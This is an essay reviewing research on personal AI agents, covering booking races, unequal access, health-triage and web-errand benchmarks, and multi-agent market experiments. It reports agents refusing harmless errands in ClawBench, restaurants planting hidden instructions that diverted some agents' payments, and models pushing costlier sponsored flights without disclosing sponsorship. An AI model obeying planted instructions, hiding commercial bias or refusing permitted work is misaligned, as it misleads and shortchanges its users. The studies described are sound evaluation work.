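Software has already caused races like this. *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller and colleagues, 2019) describes scalpers who use software to book free appointments under false names. Once they find a buyer, they cancel the booking and instantly rebook the slot in the buyer's name. Scalpers have resold appointments at prestigious Chinese hospitals for up to 50 times the official price. A personal agent wouldn't need to resell appointments, but it would also get them by being faster than a human.

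Hakimov and colleagues propose that offices collect applications for a set period, such as a day, and then assign appointments by lottery. Cancelled appointments go into the next lottery, so a scalper can't pass them to a customer. In their laboratory experiments with this system, fewer than 20 percent of the would-be scalpers were still entering the market by the final round, and they made no profit. In the clinic example, a lottery would again give all 200 people a 50 percent chance, provided they all knew about it and applied in time. The clinic would still have to check identities to stop someone with many agents from entering many times.

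Another method is to separate registration from booking. *No Screening is More Efficient with Multiple Objects* (2024) describes how British Columbia had residents register once for vaccination, then invited them to book as supply and age eligibility allowed. Singapore also sent booking links as appointments became available. If invitations go out in small batches, a fast agent can only beat the other people in its batch to an appointment.

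But a lottery doesn't account for urgency. The woman with low haemoglobin should have a better chance than somebody who wants a routine check. The clinic could ask patients to describe their symptoms and see the most urgent cases first, but then patients' agents would compete to make the symptoms sound urgent.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied what happens to written applications in such a contest. On Freelancer.com, where people bid for short coding jobs, employers used to value a well-tailored proposal. Improving the tailoring by one standard deviation, the typical spread among proposals, helped a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26. This made sense because workers who put in the effort to tailor a proposal were more likely to complete the job. After language models made tailoring easy, employers valued it much less, and it stopped predicting who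 would do the work well.

Galdin and Silbert then used data from before language models to simulate a market in which employers could learn nothing from proposals. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. So although giving everyone the same help restores the old outcome in the appointment race, it doesn't always do so, and it can destroy the information that people used to make good choices. A clinic in this position would turn away sicker patients, and would probably have to rely on evidence that an agent can't polish, such as the blood test itself.

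### Help that doesn't run out

An agent can explain a blood test to one patient without depriving another of an explanation. The same is true of translating a discharge letter, finding a mistake in a bill or helping a child with fractions. People without an agent miss out on this help but are no worse off than before, unless it later gives others an advantage over them in a competition, as when the child sits an exam for a limited number of school places.

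Good explanations can also change how many people seek specialist care. Suppose agents correctly tell 50 of the 200 people seeking appointments at the clinic that they don't need a specialist. The remaining 150 then have a 67 percent chance of an appointment. If agents instead alert another 100 people to symptoms they had ignored, 300 people compete and the chance falls to 33 percent. That could still be an improvement, but only if the newcomers are sicker than the people they displace and the clinic can tell.

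### A lawyer for everyone

In his August essay for Meta, Zuckerberg imagines a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had such a lawyer, he argues, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, justice would be fairer and more efficient than it is today, when one side often has more skill and money. He makes similar arguments about business and cybersecurity, and claims more generally that people with powerful agents will keep each other, companies and governments in check.

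The argument is strongest as a comparison with today. Lawsuits turn at least partly on the facts, and the facts should count for more when both sides have equally good lawyers. A tenant who now faces a landlord's solicitor alone could gain a great deal.

But the argument holds only if the lawyers are roughly equal, and Meta's plan to auction extra computing power on top of its free versions doesn't make them so. Zuckerberg says the auction would give buyers the lowest possible price and direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. An auction allocates capacity by what people will pay, though, and a landlord with 40 flats can pay more than a tenant. A commentary on Jeremy Daly's blog points out that if computing power is scarce enough to auction, the wealthy will get more of it, and if it is truly abundant, there is nothing to auction.

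*No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals* (Brandtzaeg, 2026) made the same objection two days after the essay appeared. Brandtzaeg, who studies the social effects of AI at the University of Oslo, writes that auctions allocate by purchasing power rather than need. He adds that equal access to agents does not give people equal power, because the companies that own the data centres still decide which models exist, how they behave and what they cost. This seems right. The tenant's agent may limit the landlord's power, but neither tenant nor landlord can do much if Meta changes its prices.

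*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests auctioning shared resources for a special currency instead of money, with every user's agent given the same amount. In one example, two agents want to book the same holiday accommodation. One gives way, and the other compensates it with currency, which it can spend on something its own user cares about more. The aim is that nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own, a test taken from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin.

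At the clinic, a patient who only needs a check-up could give up Monday's appointment and keep the credit for later. Tomašev and colleagues admit that better agents might still bid more cleverly, and that people without agents would need another arrangement. Equal budgets would also be hard on chronically ill patients, who need far more appointments than healthy people.

Much of the disagreement between Zuckerberg and Brandtzaeg depends on how much extra computing power improves an agent. If the gains shrink quickly, a free agent may be good enough for most purposes. Sharp and colleagues expect broad access to basic agents but continued inequality in the most valuable uses. They suggest tracking who uses agents by income and region, comparing free and premium agents on the same tasks, and setting stronger agents against weaker ones.

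Zuckerberg is more likely to be right if tenants with free agents do about as well against rich landlords as against poor ones, or if gaps between rich and poor in court rulings or benefit claims shrink as free agents spread. Brandtzaeg is more likely to be right if paid agents regularly beat free ones, or if a provider can raise prices or weaken its free version without losing many users. The early evidence on negotiation favours Brandtzaeg. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which more capable assistants got better deals for their users.

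Governments could also guarantee everyone a minimum quality of agent. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that justice requires everyone to have an agent good enough to be useful, even if some people have better ones. A government might run a public agent or subsidise private ones, though relying on a single provider could lock everyone in and weaken competition. A guaranteed minimum would work well for explaining blood tests but would do little for people competing for appointments against faster agents, so the clinic would still need to change its booking rules.

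Brandtzaeg has another objection, which would apply even if all agents were equal. He uses the term "AI individualism" for a shift from networks of people towards AI agents tailored to each user. If you ask a neighbour rather than an agent to recommend a clinic, you may owe the neighbour a favour, and you will probably talk again. He fears that people will gradually stop forming these weak ties, and that a society of well-served individuals will be worse at solving problems that require collective action, such as pandemics and climate change.

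He concedes that an agent can be vital to someone who is isolated or overworked. Studies of chatbots and loneliness are relevant to his worry, but to test it they would also need to measure whether people with agents ask less of their friends and neighbours and do less for them. If people instead devote the time they save to each other, his worry would look misplaced.

### Who gets a human

The sociologist Allison Pugh worries that the rich will keep human care while everyone else gets machines. She has interviewed more than 100 people in jobs such as teaching, therapy and medicine that depend on what she calls "connective labor", the work of making another person feel seen. In *An Inequality Of Being Seen*, an essay from the coronavirus pandemic, she observed that affluent people were hiring personal trainers and chefs while poorer people increasingly got automated services. Nearly half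 of Utah's four-year-olds were enrolled in online preschool programmes. The New York Times' *Human interaction is now a luxury good* extends the contrast to medicine, where the very wealthy have unhurried concierge doctors and others wait a long time for 15-minute appointments.

Pugh describes a nurse practitioner who cared for a homeless man's wounded feet at a shelter in Philadelphia. The nurse knew the care wouldn't change much, because he would soon be walking on them again, but thought that few people ever looked him in the eye. An agent might have found him a foot clinic, but it could not have given him that human attention. Pugh does allow that people who pay attention to you may also judge you, and engineers say that patients and students are more honest with a computer.

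The usual answer is that without a machine, many people would get no care at all. The engineers behind the preschool programmes Pugh describes claimed only that the programmes were "better than nothing". Pugh accepts that they may be right, but asks whether nothing is the best that society can offer poor children.

Dynamist Blog calculated in 2020 that round-the-clock human care at $11 an hour costs $96,360 a year, before room, board and medical treatment. No country could easily afford that for everyone who might want it. But shorter kinds of help, such as twenty minutes with a nurse to discuss a blood test, cost far less.

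The agent helps the woman with low haemoglobin because without it she would probably search online on Friday evening and worry all weekend. Whether it still helps her in five years depends partly on the clinic. If the clinic closes its nurse phone line because patients now have agents, hers will still be better than nothing, but agents will be part of the reason she has no nurse to call. Pugh expects many employers to cut the staff they can.

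A more hopeful possibility is that machines will take over routine work and give staff more time with people. In October 2026, on Bernstein's podcast *AI and Human Connections*, Pugh described a hospital chaplain who had to record her visits on three separate platforms. Software that did this for her would free up time, which the hospital could use to let her stay longer with each patient or to assign her more patients.

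Pugh's worry would gain support if clinics and schools in poor areas cut staff or shortened appointments after agents arrived, while those in rich areas did not. It would lose support if people who used to get no care began reaching doctors through their agents, and if staff spent as much time with poor patients as before. Babylon's health app in Rwanda is one encouraging case because it ended up connecting people with human health workers.

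## Tests on set tasks: medical cases and everyday errands

The simplest way to judge an agent is to give it a task with a known answer. Researchers write a medical case or an errand, experts decide what a good result looks like, and no real user gets hurt if the agent fails. The researchers can also run the same case many times with one detail changed, which they couldn't do with patients.

Such a test measures what a system can do once it has been given the facts, but not what people tell the system or what they do with its answer. The woman with low haemoglobin might not mention her ibuprofen, or might read good advice and wait three months anyway. A high score is therefore weaker evidence that the system will help people than it seems, and in one experiment people using a chatbot did worse than the chatbot alone. A low score can also mislead, because in a real conversation the system might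 have asked a question that the test didn't allow.

### Google's three-part health agent

*The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Google that splits the work among three sub-agents. The data science agent calculates trends from fitness tracker data. The domain expert agent interprets symptoms, medical records and blood tests. The health coach agent helps the user set goals and stick to them. A coordinating program decides which sub-agents should handle a question and combines their answers.

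The researchers tested the prototype on ten tasks. The data science agent had to turn vague questions, such as "Am I getting more fit recently?", into sound analyses, with a sensible period, suitable measures and a check that there was enough data. The domain expert agent answered 2,145 multiple-choice questions and suggested diagnoses for 1,511 descriptions of symptoms. Doctors judged how well it interpreted health data for 30 personas, and professional health coaches judged the coaching. Experts and ordinary users spent about 1,100 hours on more than 7,000 annotations. Over half of the annotations concerned the complete system, which they judged on 50 personas drawn from real people's tracker data, blood tests and questionnaires.

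Heydari and colleagues compared each sub-agent with one alternative and the complete system with two, all running on Google's Gemini 2 models. They report that each sub-agent did better than its alternative, which is evidence that dividing the work helps. The study doesn't show that the advice made anybody healthier, because the complete system advised personas and no real person had to follow its plan. Gemini 2 is also several generations old, and a newer model might gain less from being split into specialists.

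### Emergencies on paper

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), the best-known test of a health product on the market, is harsher. It examined the version that OpenAI launched in January. The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They then varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting to care. This gave 16 variants of each of the 60 cases, for a total of 960 replies. ChatGPT Health had to choose among staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now. Three doctors had set the right answers using clinical guidelines.

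In a test published in *Nature Medicine* in February, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than needed in 33 of 64 replies (52 percent) about clear emergencies. This is not a rate for all emergencies, because the replies covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acid build up in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an additional test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 replies.

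ChatGPT Health identified obvious emergencies but did badly on the asthma case, which was still developing. It identified the patient's rising carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences.

Adding findings such as laboratory results raised overall accuracy from 55 to 78 percent, which supports connecting an agent to medical records. But in the case of a 27-year-old who said he had thought about taking a lot of pills, a banner offering crisis help appeared in all 16 replies when the system was given no laboratory results and in none of the 16 when it was given normal ones. Those results had no bearing on his danger, so extra data can evidently also make a system's replies worse.

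OpenAI rejected the method. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, OpenAI also argued that it built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people could use it at the time. Ramaswamy and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that real patients leave out symptoms and misapply advice, so a system that fails with tidy information is unlikely to do better in practice.

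Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They ran the same 60 cases, without the 16 variants, through six other models and changed only the wording of the case and the form of the answer. On the four emergency cases, the models under-triaged 17 percent of the time with the original format, which required a letter from A to D and allowed no questions. When the case read like a patient's message and the models could answer freely, the rate rose to 50 percent. With the patient's message and a forced letter, it was 21 percent.

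The more natural format, free answers, made OpenAI look worse at least partly because of the scoring. All the free answers that counted as under-triage told the patient to get care the same day, but the scale has no such option, so the graders put them under "24 to 48 hours". Also, 60 percent of the free answers made more urgent care depend on something the patient was to check or report, which a single-message test can't score. In a separate set of cases, which language models wrote under a physician's direction, free answers did better. Gemini 3.1 Pro sent an asthma patient to the emergency department in 0 of 25 replies when it had to pick a letter, and in 25 of 25 when it could write freely.

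So 52 percent isn't a reliable estimate of how often ChatGPT misses emergencies, then or now. OpenAI's reply doesn't rebut the asthma result, though, because a patient whose breathing is failing needs the emergency department now, and "today" could be too late. Neither study tests what OpenAI says the product is for, because neither let patients answer questions.

### How newer models score

OpenAI has replaced the models behind ChatGPT's health answers since that test. Its main benchmark is HealthBench Professional, a set of realistic health conversations with physician-written scoring guides. According to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, about a third of the examples come from physicians trying to find the models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations are over-represented by a factor of 3.5. Physicians who wrote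 their own answers, with unlimited time and internet access, scored 43.7.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol, which paying ChatGPT users got for health in July, scored 60.5, although the version in ordinary ChatGPT conversations differs slightly from the one tested. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 52.1. The scores are shares of the available points, adjusted for length, so a score of 63.4 doesn't mean the model was wrong more than a third of the time.

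OpenAI wrote this test, ran its competitors' models on it and used one of its own models as the grader, which is a reason to distrust small gaps between companies. The gap between the best models and the physicians is much larger, and a second comparison also favored a model over physicians. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 answers and rated those from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model for free accounts, above those written by other physicians. The model also missed fewer warning signs and more often asked for context when it needed some. This comparison used physicians as graders, though OpenAI still chose the conversations. Current models probably write better answers to health questions than most doctors would type, but neither test measures a doctor's ability to examine a patient in a clinic.

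Chatbots that do better on average can still make dangerous mistakes. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested chatbots on questions about breathing problems, the area where ChatGPT Health had done worst. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended less urgent care than needed in 7 of 150 replies, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 14 and Grok 4.1 in 20. Among each chatbot's 50 replies to high-risk questions, the numbers were 4, 8 and 11. Four replies are too few to estimate a rate precisely, but OpenAI says more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness questions, so even a rate of 1 or 2 percent would affect many people.

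### Errands on the live web

An errand seldom has one right answer. Dozens of bags under $75 are suitable for a full day's hiking, and prices will have changed by next week. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore fixes the conditions for success in advance and leaves the choice to the agent. In one of its 77 tasks, the agent must recommend one to three studio flats. The costs should add up and stay within the limit, the landlord's own page should support the rent and the date, and the recommendation should help the person decide. A language model scored the results and agreed with human graders almost as well as they agreed with each other.

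The test dates from November 2026 and includes recent models. The two best passed 55 percent of the tasks.

| Model | All tasks | Looking things up | Comparing options | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55% | 50% | 48% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 44% | 48% | 67% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49% | 50% | 44% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 50% | 36% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 48% | 50% | 32% | 50% |
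| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25% | 31% | 8% | 33% |

The pass mark is strict, requiring at least 85 percent overall and at least 3 out of 5 on every part of the work. When the best agents lost points on a part, they usually lost only one, so many of the failed attempts would still have been useful to someone who read them critically. That critical reading is missing when an agent acts on its own findings.

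The strongest agents' most common research error was to add details that the cited page didn't contain. When asked for ways to grow a bookshop's newsletter, Opus 5.5 proposed a scheme with several rewards, but the source supported only one of them. Other errors involved requirements the user hadn't stated. One user wanted to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, to rent to holidaymakers, and asked for a quick check of the market. GPT-6 Sol noted that the property must be legally eligible but never looked up whether local rules allow such rentals, and the plan is worthless if they don't. In more than half of these cases, the strongest agents had come across the missing point but left it out of the final document or buried it. For the woman choosing a specialist, the equivalent would be an agent reading that she needs a referral and not telling her.

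Huang and colleagues also provide some of the comparison between cheap and expensive agents that Sharp and colleagues wanted. GPT-6 Sol passed 30 percent of tasks at its lowest reasoning effort and 45 percent at its highest, which cost five times as much. This supports Brandtzaeg's worry that people who can buy more computing power will get better service. Yet one step up in effort raised the cost by 22 percent and slightly lowered the pass rate. The software around the model also affected the results. The small model GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32 percent of tasks in OpenAI's own agent software, for about ten cents each, and 13 percent in another company's. A provider could therefore improve a free agent considerably without giving it a bigger model.

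These tasks mostly stop at a recommendation or a plan. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could complete 153 errands on 144 real websites, such as making purchases, reserving appointments and applying for jobs. Its software let the agent do everything up to the last click, then blocked the request before it reached the company. In April 2026 the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33 percent. Newer models have replaced all the ones tested, so that figure is out of date, but the causes of failure may last longer. Websites blocked agents as suspected bots, some models refused harmless requests because the action had consequences, and others stopped just before the final step. Better models should fix the last two problems, but a website's decision to block bots doesn't depend on how capable they are. The test also left out errands that require a code sent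 to a phone or a check of government identity documents, which clinics and banks often demand.

Agents do much better in some other tests. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), success rates by type of site for agents that operate a computer through its screen ranged from 67 percent on housing sites (OpenAI's agent) to 93 percent on chat sites (Anthropic's). GPT-6 Astra scores 73 percent, with partial credit, on an offline version of OSWorld 2.0, a general test of computer use. Much of the difference from *ClawBench* must come from the tasks and the older models, but the live web adds other problems. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that a failure on a live site doesn't separate what the agent couldn't do from what the site didn't allow or state.

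The answer key can be wrong too. *WebFovea* (2026) reviewed 100 public tasks on live websites and found that 13 had reference answers that were out of date or used a different definition, and that 16 sites were unreachable from the researchers' network. A score on live sites can therefore understate an agent's ability. It may still be a fair guide to what a user would experience, since someone who needs an appointment is left without one whether the agent or the website failed.

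Agents leave many errands unfinished even on websites that researchers control. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) lists incomplete workflows, wrong selections and stopping too early among the common failures, and many unsuccessful runs reached the 50-step limit. Agents also answered from a title or a nearby line of text without opening the document they had been asked about.

### Twenty steps in a row

Long errands are hard even for an agent that rarely makes a mistake. Booking the specialist might take 20 steps, such as reading the record, finding clinics, checking the insurance, choosing the type of visit and filling in each part of the form. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, all *n* steps succeed with probability *pⁿ*. A 20-step errand therefore succeeds 67 percent of the time at 98 percent per step, and 36 percent of the time at 95 percent.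 To get nine in ten of these errands right, the agent needs about 99.5 percent per step.

This changes a great deal if the agent checks its work. Suppose it reviews each step, notices a share *c* of its errors, and retries the step once when it notices an error, with the same 98 percent chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.98 + 0.02 × *c* × 0.98.

| Share of errors noticed | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
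|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 67% |
| Half | 99.0% | 81% |
| Nine in ten | 99.8% | 95% |
| All | 99.96% | 99% |

An agent that notices its mistakes can therefore be far more dependable than its raw error rate suggests. Some mistakes are easy to notice. Leaving the date of birth off a form triggers an error message, for example, but booking a routine visit instead of an urgent one does not. If the agent chose the routine visit because it misread the blood test as harmless, it will probably misread it again when it checks. A second model, or the patient herself if she reads what she approves, is more likely to catch that error.

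Some steps also can't be undone. An agent can fill in a form again, but it can't unsend an email and may not get a deposit back. If one of the 20 steps can't be undone and the agent notices nine in ten errors on the rest, the overall success rate falls only from 95 to 94 percent. But the extra failures are the most damaging, so it makes sense to put the most careful check just before the payment rather than spread approval requests evenly over the errand.

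The agent could instead repeat the whole errand. If each attempt independently has a 67 percent chance of success, at least one of two attempts would succeed 89 percent of the time. This requires that the agent can tell the first attempt failed, and that the first attempt left nothing behind, such as a booking that the second would duplicate. But a 67 percent success rate could also mean that two thirds of clinics accept the agent and the rest block it. In that case, repeated attempts at the same clinic would not raise the rate.

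## Simulations and market experiments: agents that trade, book and recommend

A personal agent running a real errand will have to deal with other agents. The clinic may use one to manage its calendar, the insurer may use one to approve referrals, and other patients' agents may be trying to book the same appointment. Tests of one agent on one task leave out these interactions, so a good score may not predict how well the agent will do when others are involved. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), for example, reports that two models working together did worse than one alone.

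Researchers put many agents into a simulated clinic or market and watch what happens. But simulated patients don't get sicker while they wait, sue anyone or warn their friends about a bad clinic. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) cautions that simulated users are not reliable stand-ins for people in general. Results also vary a lot between models, so a percentage from a simulation applies to the models and setting tested and may be quite wrong for other models.

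### One agent each, or one for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared groups served by a single agent with groups in which each person had their own agent and the agents could message each other. The 77 scenarios covered four settings in which people competed for something scarce: a clinic's calendar, a group food order or trip, a budget for AI computing, and a queue of software changes waiting for release. The models could easily handle each request on its own. On average, groups with one agent per person did worse in all four settings.

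The simulated clinic was fully booked, so to fit in an urgent patient, an agent had to move somebody's routine appointment and find that person another one. A run counted as a success for a patient only if the agent did both in time. The urgent patient explained everything in one call in half of the scenarios, while in the rest the facts came out over several calls. In one scenario, a 77-year-old man on the blood thinner warfarin calls only to move next week's blood test. His daughter, calling about her inhaler, mentions that a dentist has just prescribed her father an antibiotic that interacts with warfarin, so he needs the test today. If father and daughter have separate agents, his agent doesn't get the information about the antibiotic.

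| Model | Facts in one call: one agent for all | Facts in one call: one agent each | Facts scattered: one agent for all | Facts scattered: one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83% | 71% | 85% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 85% | 60% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 93% | 93% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 90% | 90% | 70% | 45% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92% | 83% | 76% | 68% |

Scattered facts explain much of the gap, but not all of it. In 80 percent of the cases with scattered facts that Opus 5 missed, at least one agent had all the facts by the end of the morning. Its agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. They also did better when they could communicate only through patient notes and the calendar (81 percent) than when they could also message each other (70 percent).

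The clinic test is limited evidence about personal agents for two reasons. Paliskara and colleagues screened the scenarios to ensure that a single Sonnet 5 agent could solve them, which somewhat favours the single agent. The agents could also open patients' charts and cancel other people's bookings. A sensible clinic would not give a patient's agent these powers, so the test is closer to a clinic with many booking agents of its own.

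The group orders are more like everyday life. In each scenario, one person made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish or eating early because of a medication schedule. A single agent honoured the request in 88 percent of runs with Opus 5 and 75 percent with Sonnet 5. When everyone had their own agent, this fell to 44 percent with Opus 5 and 37 percent with Sonnet 5.

The orders probably failed because the agent placing them, though nearly always sent the request, had the message in view for only 47 to 67 percent of orders, depending on the model. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73 percent of these reruns honoured the request, compared with 46 percent of reruns without the rule. The agents also interfered with each other. In about two thirds to three quarters of runs, depending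 on the model, at least one agent edited the order in a way that went against the request.

When agents shared a computing budget, they often failed by doing nothing. As groups grew from four people to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. Groups in which each person had an Opus 5 agent achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, while a single agent achieved 64 percent. Groups of four and eight did better than the single agent once they had a lead agent that had no jobs of its own and was told to rank everyone's jobs by value. Paliskara and colleagues take this as a sign that no agent had been taking responsibility for the shared budget.

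In the clinic, three extra instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 71 to 95 percent when each person had their own agent. A single agent acting for everyone reached 84 percent, but without those instructions. So personal agents needn't make a group worse off, but the remedies mostly have to come from whoever runs the calendar or the checkout. A clinic can build them into its booking system, just as it can replace a race for appointments with a lottery. A group of friends whose agents meet in a chat may have nobody to do this.

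A single agent that serves everyone faces different problems, because it must keep one patient's secrets from another and decide whose request comes first. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in this role on a benchmark called *Muses-Bench*. Gemini 3 Pro had the best average score, 85.6 percent, but no model scored above 64.8 percent on arranging meetings for several people. Grok 3 Mini scored 99.6 percent on privacy but only 60.1 percent on usefulness.

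Personal agents may also get in each other's way because they are too similar. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs if they spread out. With OpenAI's Sol, they completed 6 on average. When each agent also received a different number, the average rose to 7.25, but when all nine received the same number, it fell to 5.12. Another model, Haiku, kept choosing the same option whatever numbers it received. If thousands of patients use agents from the same provider, and those agents read the same list of clinics, many patients could end up queuing for the same clinic. The provider could probably reduce the crowding by giving each agent a slightly different starting point.

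### Agents on both sides of a market

Microsoft researchers built a larger simulation, *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025). Agents for 100 invented customers looked for meals among 300 invented restaurants, each with its own agent. Each customer wanted one to three dishes and one or two amenities, such as parking. The customer's agent searched, asked questions, received offers and paid.

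Bansal and colleagues valued a suitable meal at twice the average cost of the dishes the customer wanted, and an unsuitable meal at nothing. If those dishes cost $20 on average, a suitable meal was worth $40, so a customer who paid $18 for it gained $22. If the restaurant lacked the parking the customer wanted, the customer lost the $18. The researchers added up these gains and losses for all customers.

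When the agents started with the three best-matching restaurants, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total gain for customers, but they did less well when they had to search for themselves. When the search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, the total gain fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few restaurants however many they saw.

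The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, doing so 60 to 100 percent of the time depending on the model and the market. They rarely accepted the third. Where prices and quality vary, this rewards sellers for answering quickly. Some restaurants put fake awards or hidden instructions in their descriptions. GPT-4o and two smaller open models often sent all their payments to restaurants that hid instructions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected.

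All of these models are now old. The experiment can't show whether people would notice a bad purchase, because no real person ate the meals. None of the agents was disloyal, so every loss came from a mistake.

*Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) gives a more favourable picture of how agents shop. Its agents looked at more listings than human shoppers do, and a low position counted less against a listing. They tended to overlook listings in the middle, but more reasoning effort reduced this. Since that effort costs money, users of cheaper agents may be more exposed to whoever controls the order of the list.

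Sellers and platforms could learn to profit from such habits without agreeing to do so. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes a platform that finds its revenue rises when it gives more weight to sellers' bids in ranking products, and sellers that find certain wording wins more sales. Neither has to know that the buyers' agents favour products near the top or respond to that wording. This would be hard to police because investigators would have no agreement to find.

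### Bargaining over real belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real people and real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude in short interviews what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got a budget of $100. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in the company's Slack without asking anyone for approval, and one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

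Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, everybody had Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each person was randomly assigned either Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. People with Opus made about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. Opus sold one lab-grown ruby for $65, while Haiku sold the same ruby for $35.

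The losing side mostly didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, people rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That split could easily be chance, but in such a small group it could also occur if most people could tell the difference. Goods changed hands only in a market where everyone had Opus, so nobody had to honor a deal that Haiku had made. Still, the ruby's owner probably couldn't have known that $35 was low without seeing the other sale.

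The choice of model made a significant difference, but telling an agent to bargain hard did not. Models also differed widely in later simulations. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models bargained with six types of supplier, from generous to stubborn. Results varied four times as much between models as between types of supplier. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), a buyer and a seller split the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. As the buyer, OpenAI's o3 kept 44 to 50 percent of that gap whatever the price range. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 30 percent when the buyer's limit was high but only 17 percent when it was low.

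This supports the worry about agentic inequality, but a better agent's advantage may not last, because it seems to depend on fairly crude habits. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that the final price tracked the first price named much more closely than it tracked the two sides' priorities, even though the agents had often worked out what the other side valued. The ruby fits this pattern, since Opus opened at $60 and Haiku at $40. A small model with a good rule for opening offers might close much of the gap.

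An agent can also reveal too much about its user. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, described a buyer to an agent in words, without stating a budget, and had it shop. From the conversation alone, the seller's side could estimate almost exactly how much the buyer would pay. If the buyer were willing to pay $10 more, the estimate would rise by nearly $10. They argue that telling the agent not to mention money would not solve this, because an agent that acts like its user reveals the user's means by how it talks. They suggest redesigning the system so that the agent knows less, which would also make it worse at finding what the user wants.

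### When a sponsor pays

The agents in those markets were meant to serve their users. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the provider's interests conflict with the user's. They gave a flight-booking assistant hidden instructions that encouraged but did not require it to favour airlines that paid a commission. The assistant then had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

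Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83 percent of the time, GPT-5.1 50 percent, Gemini 3 Pro 37 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 28 percent. On average, models recommended it to 64 percent of users who seemed well off and 49 percent of those who seemed poor.

Wu and colleagues also separated three influences on the choice: a general bias towards the sponsor, the extra cost as a share of the user's wealth, and the size of the commission. Most models favoured the sponsor and took some account of the user's wealth, but responded less consistently to the commission. Unlike the agent in the two-clinic calculation, which switches when the commission gets large enough, these models often switched because a sentence in their instructions suggested it.

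In another test, the user asked to book a particular airline that paid nothing. Models often brought up a sponsored flight anyway. On average, they did not disclose the sponsorship in 65 percent of those replies and left out the price in 21 percent, though Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights. Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the models least willing to recommend the more expensive flight, but it did not disclose the sponsorship in nearly every such reply. Good behaviour on one measure is therefore a poor guide to behaviour on another. Telling a model to serve only the customer usually helped, but even then GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 percent of the time.

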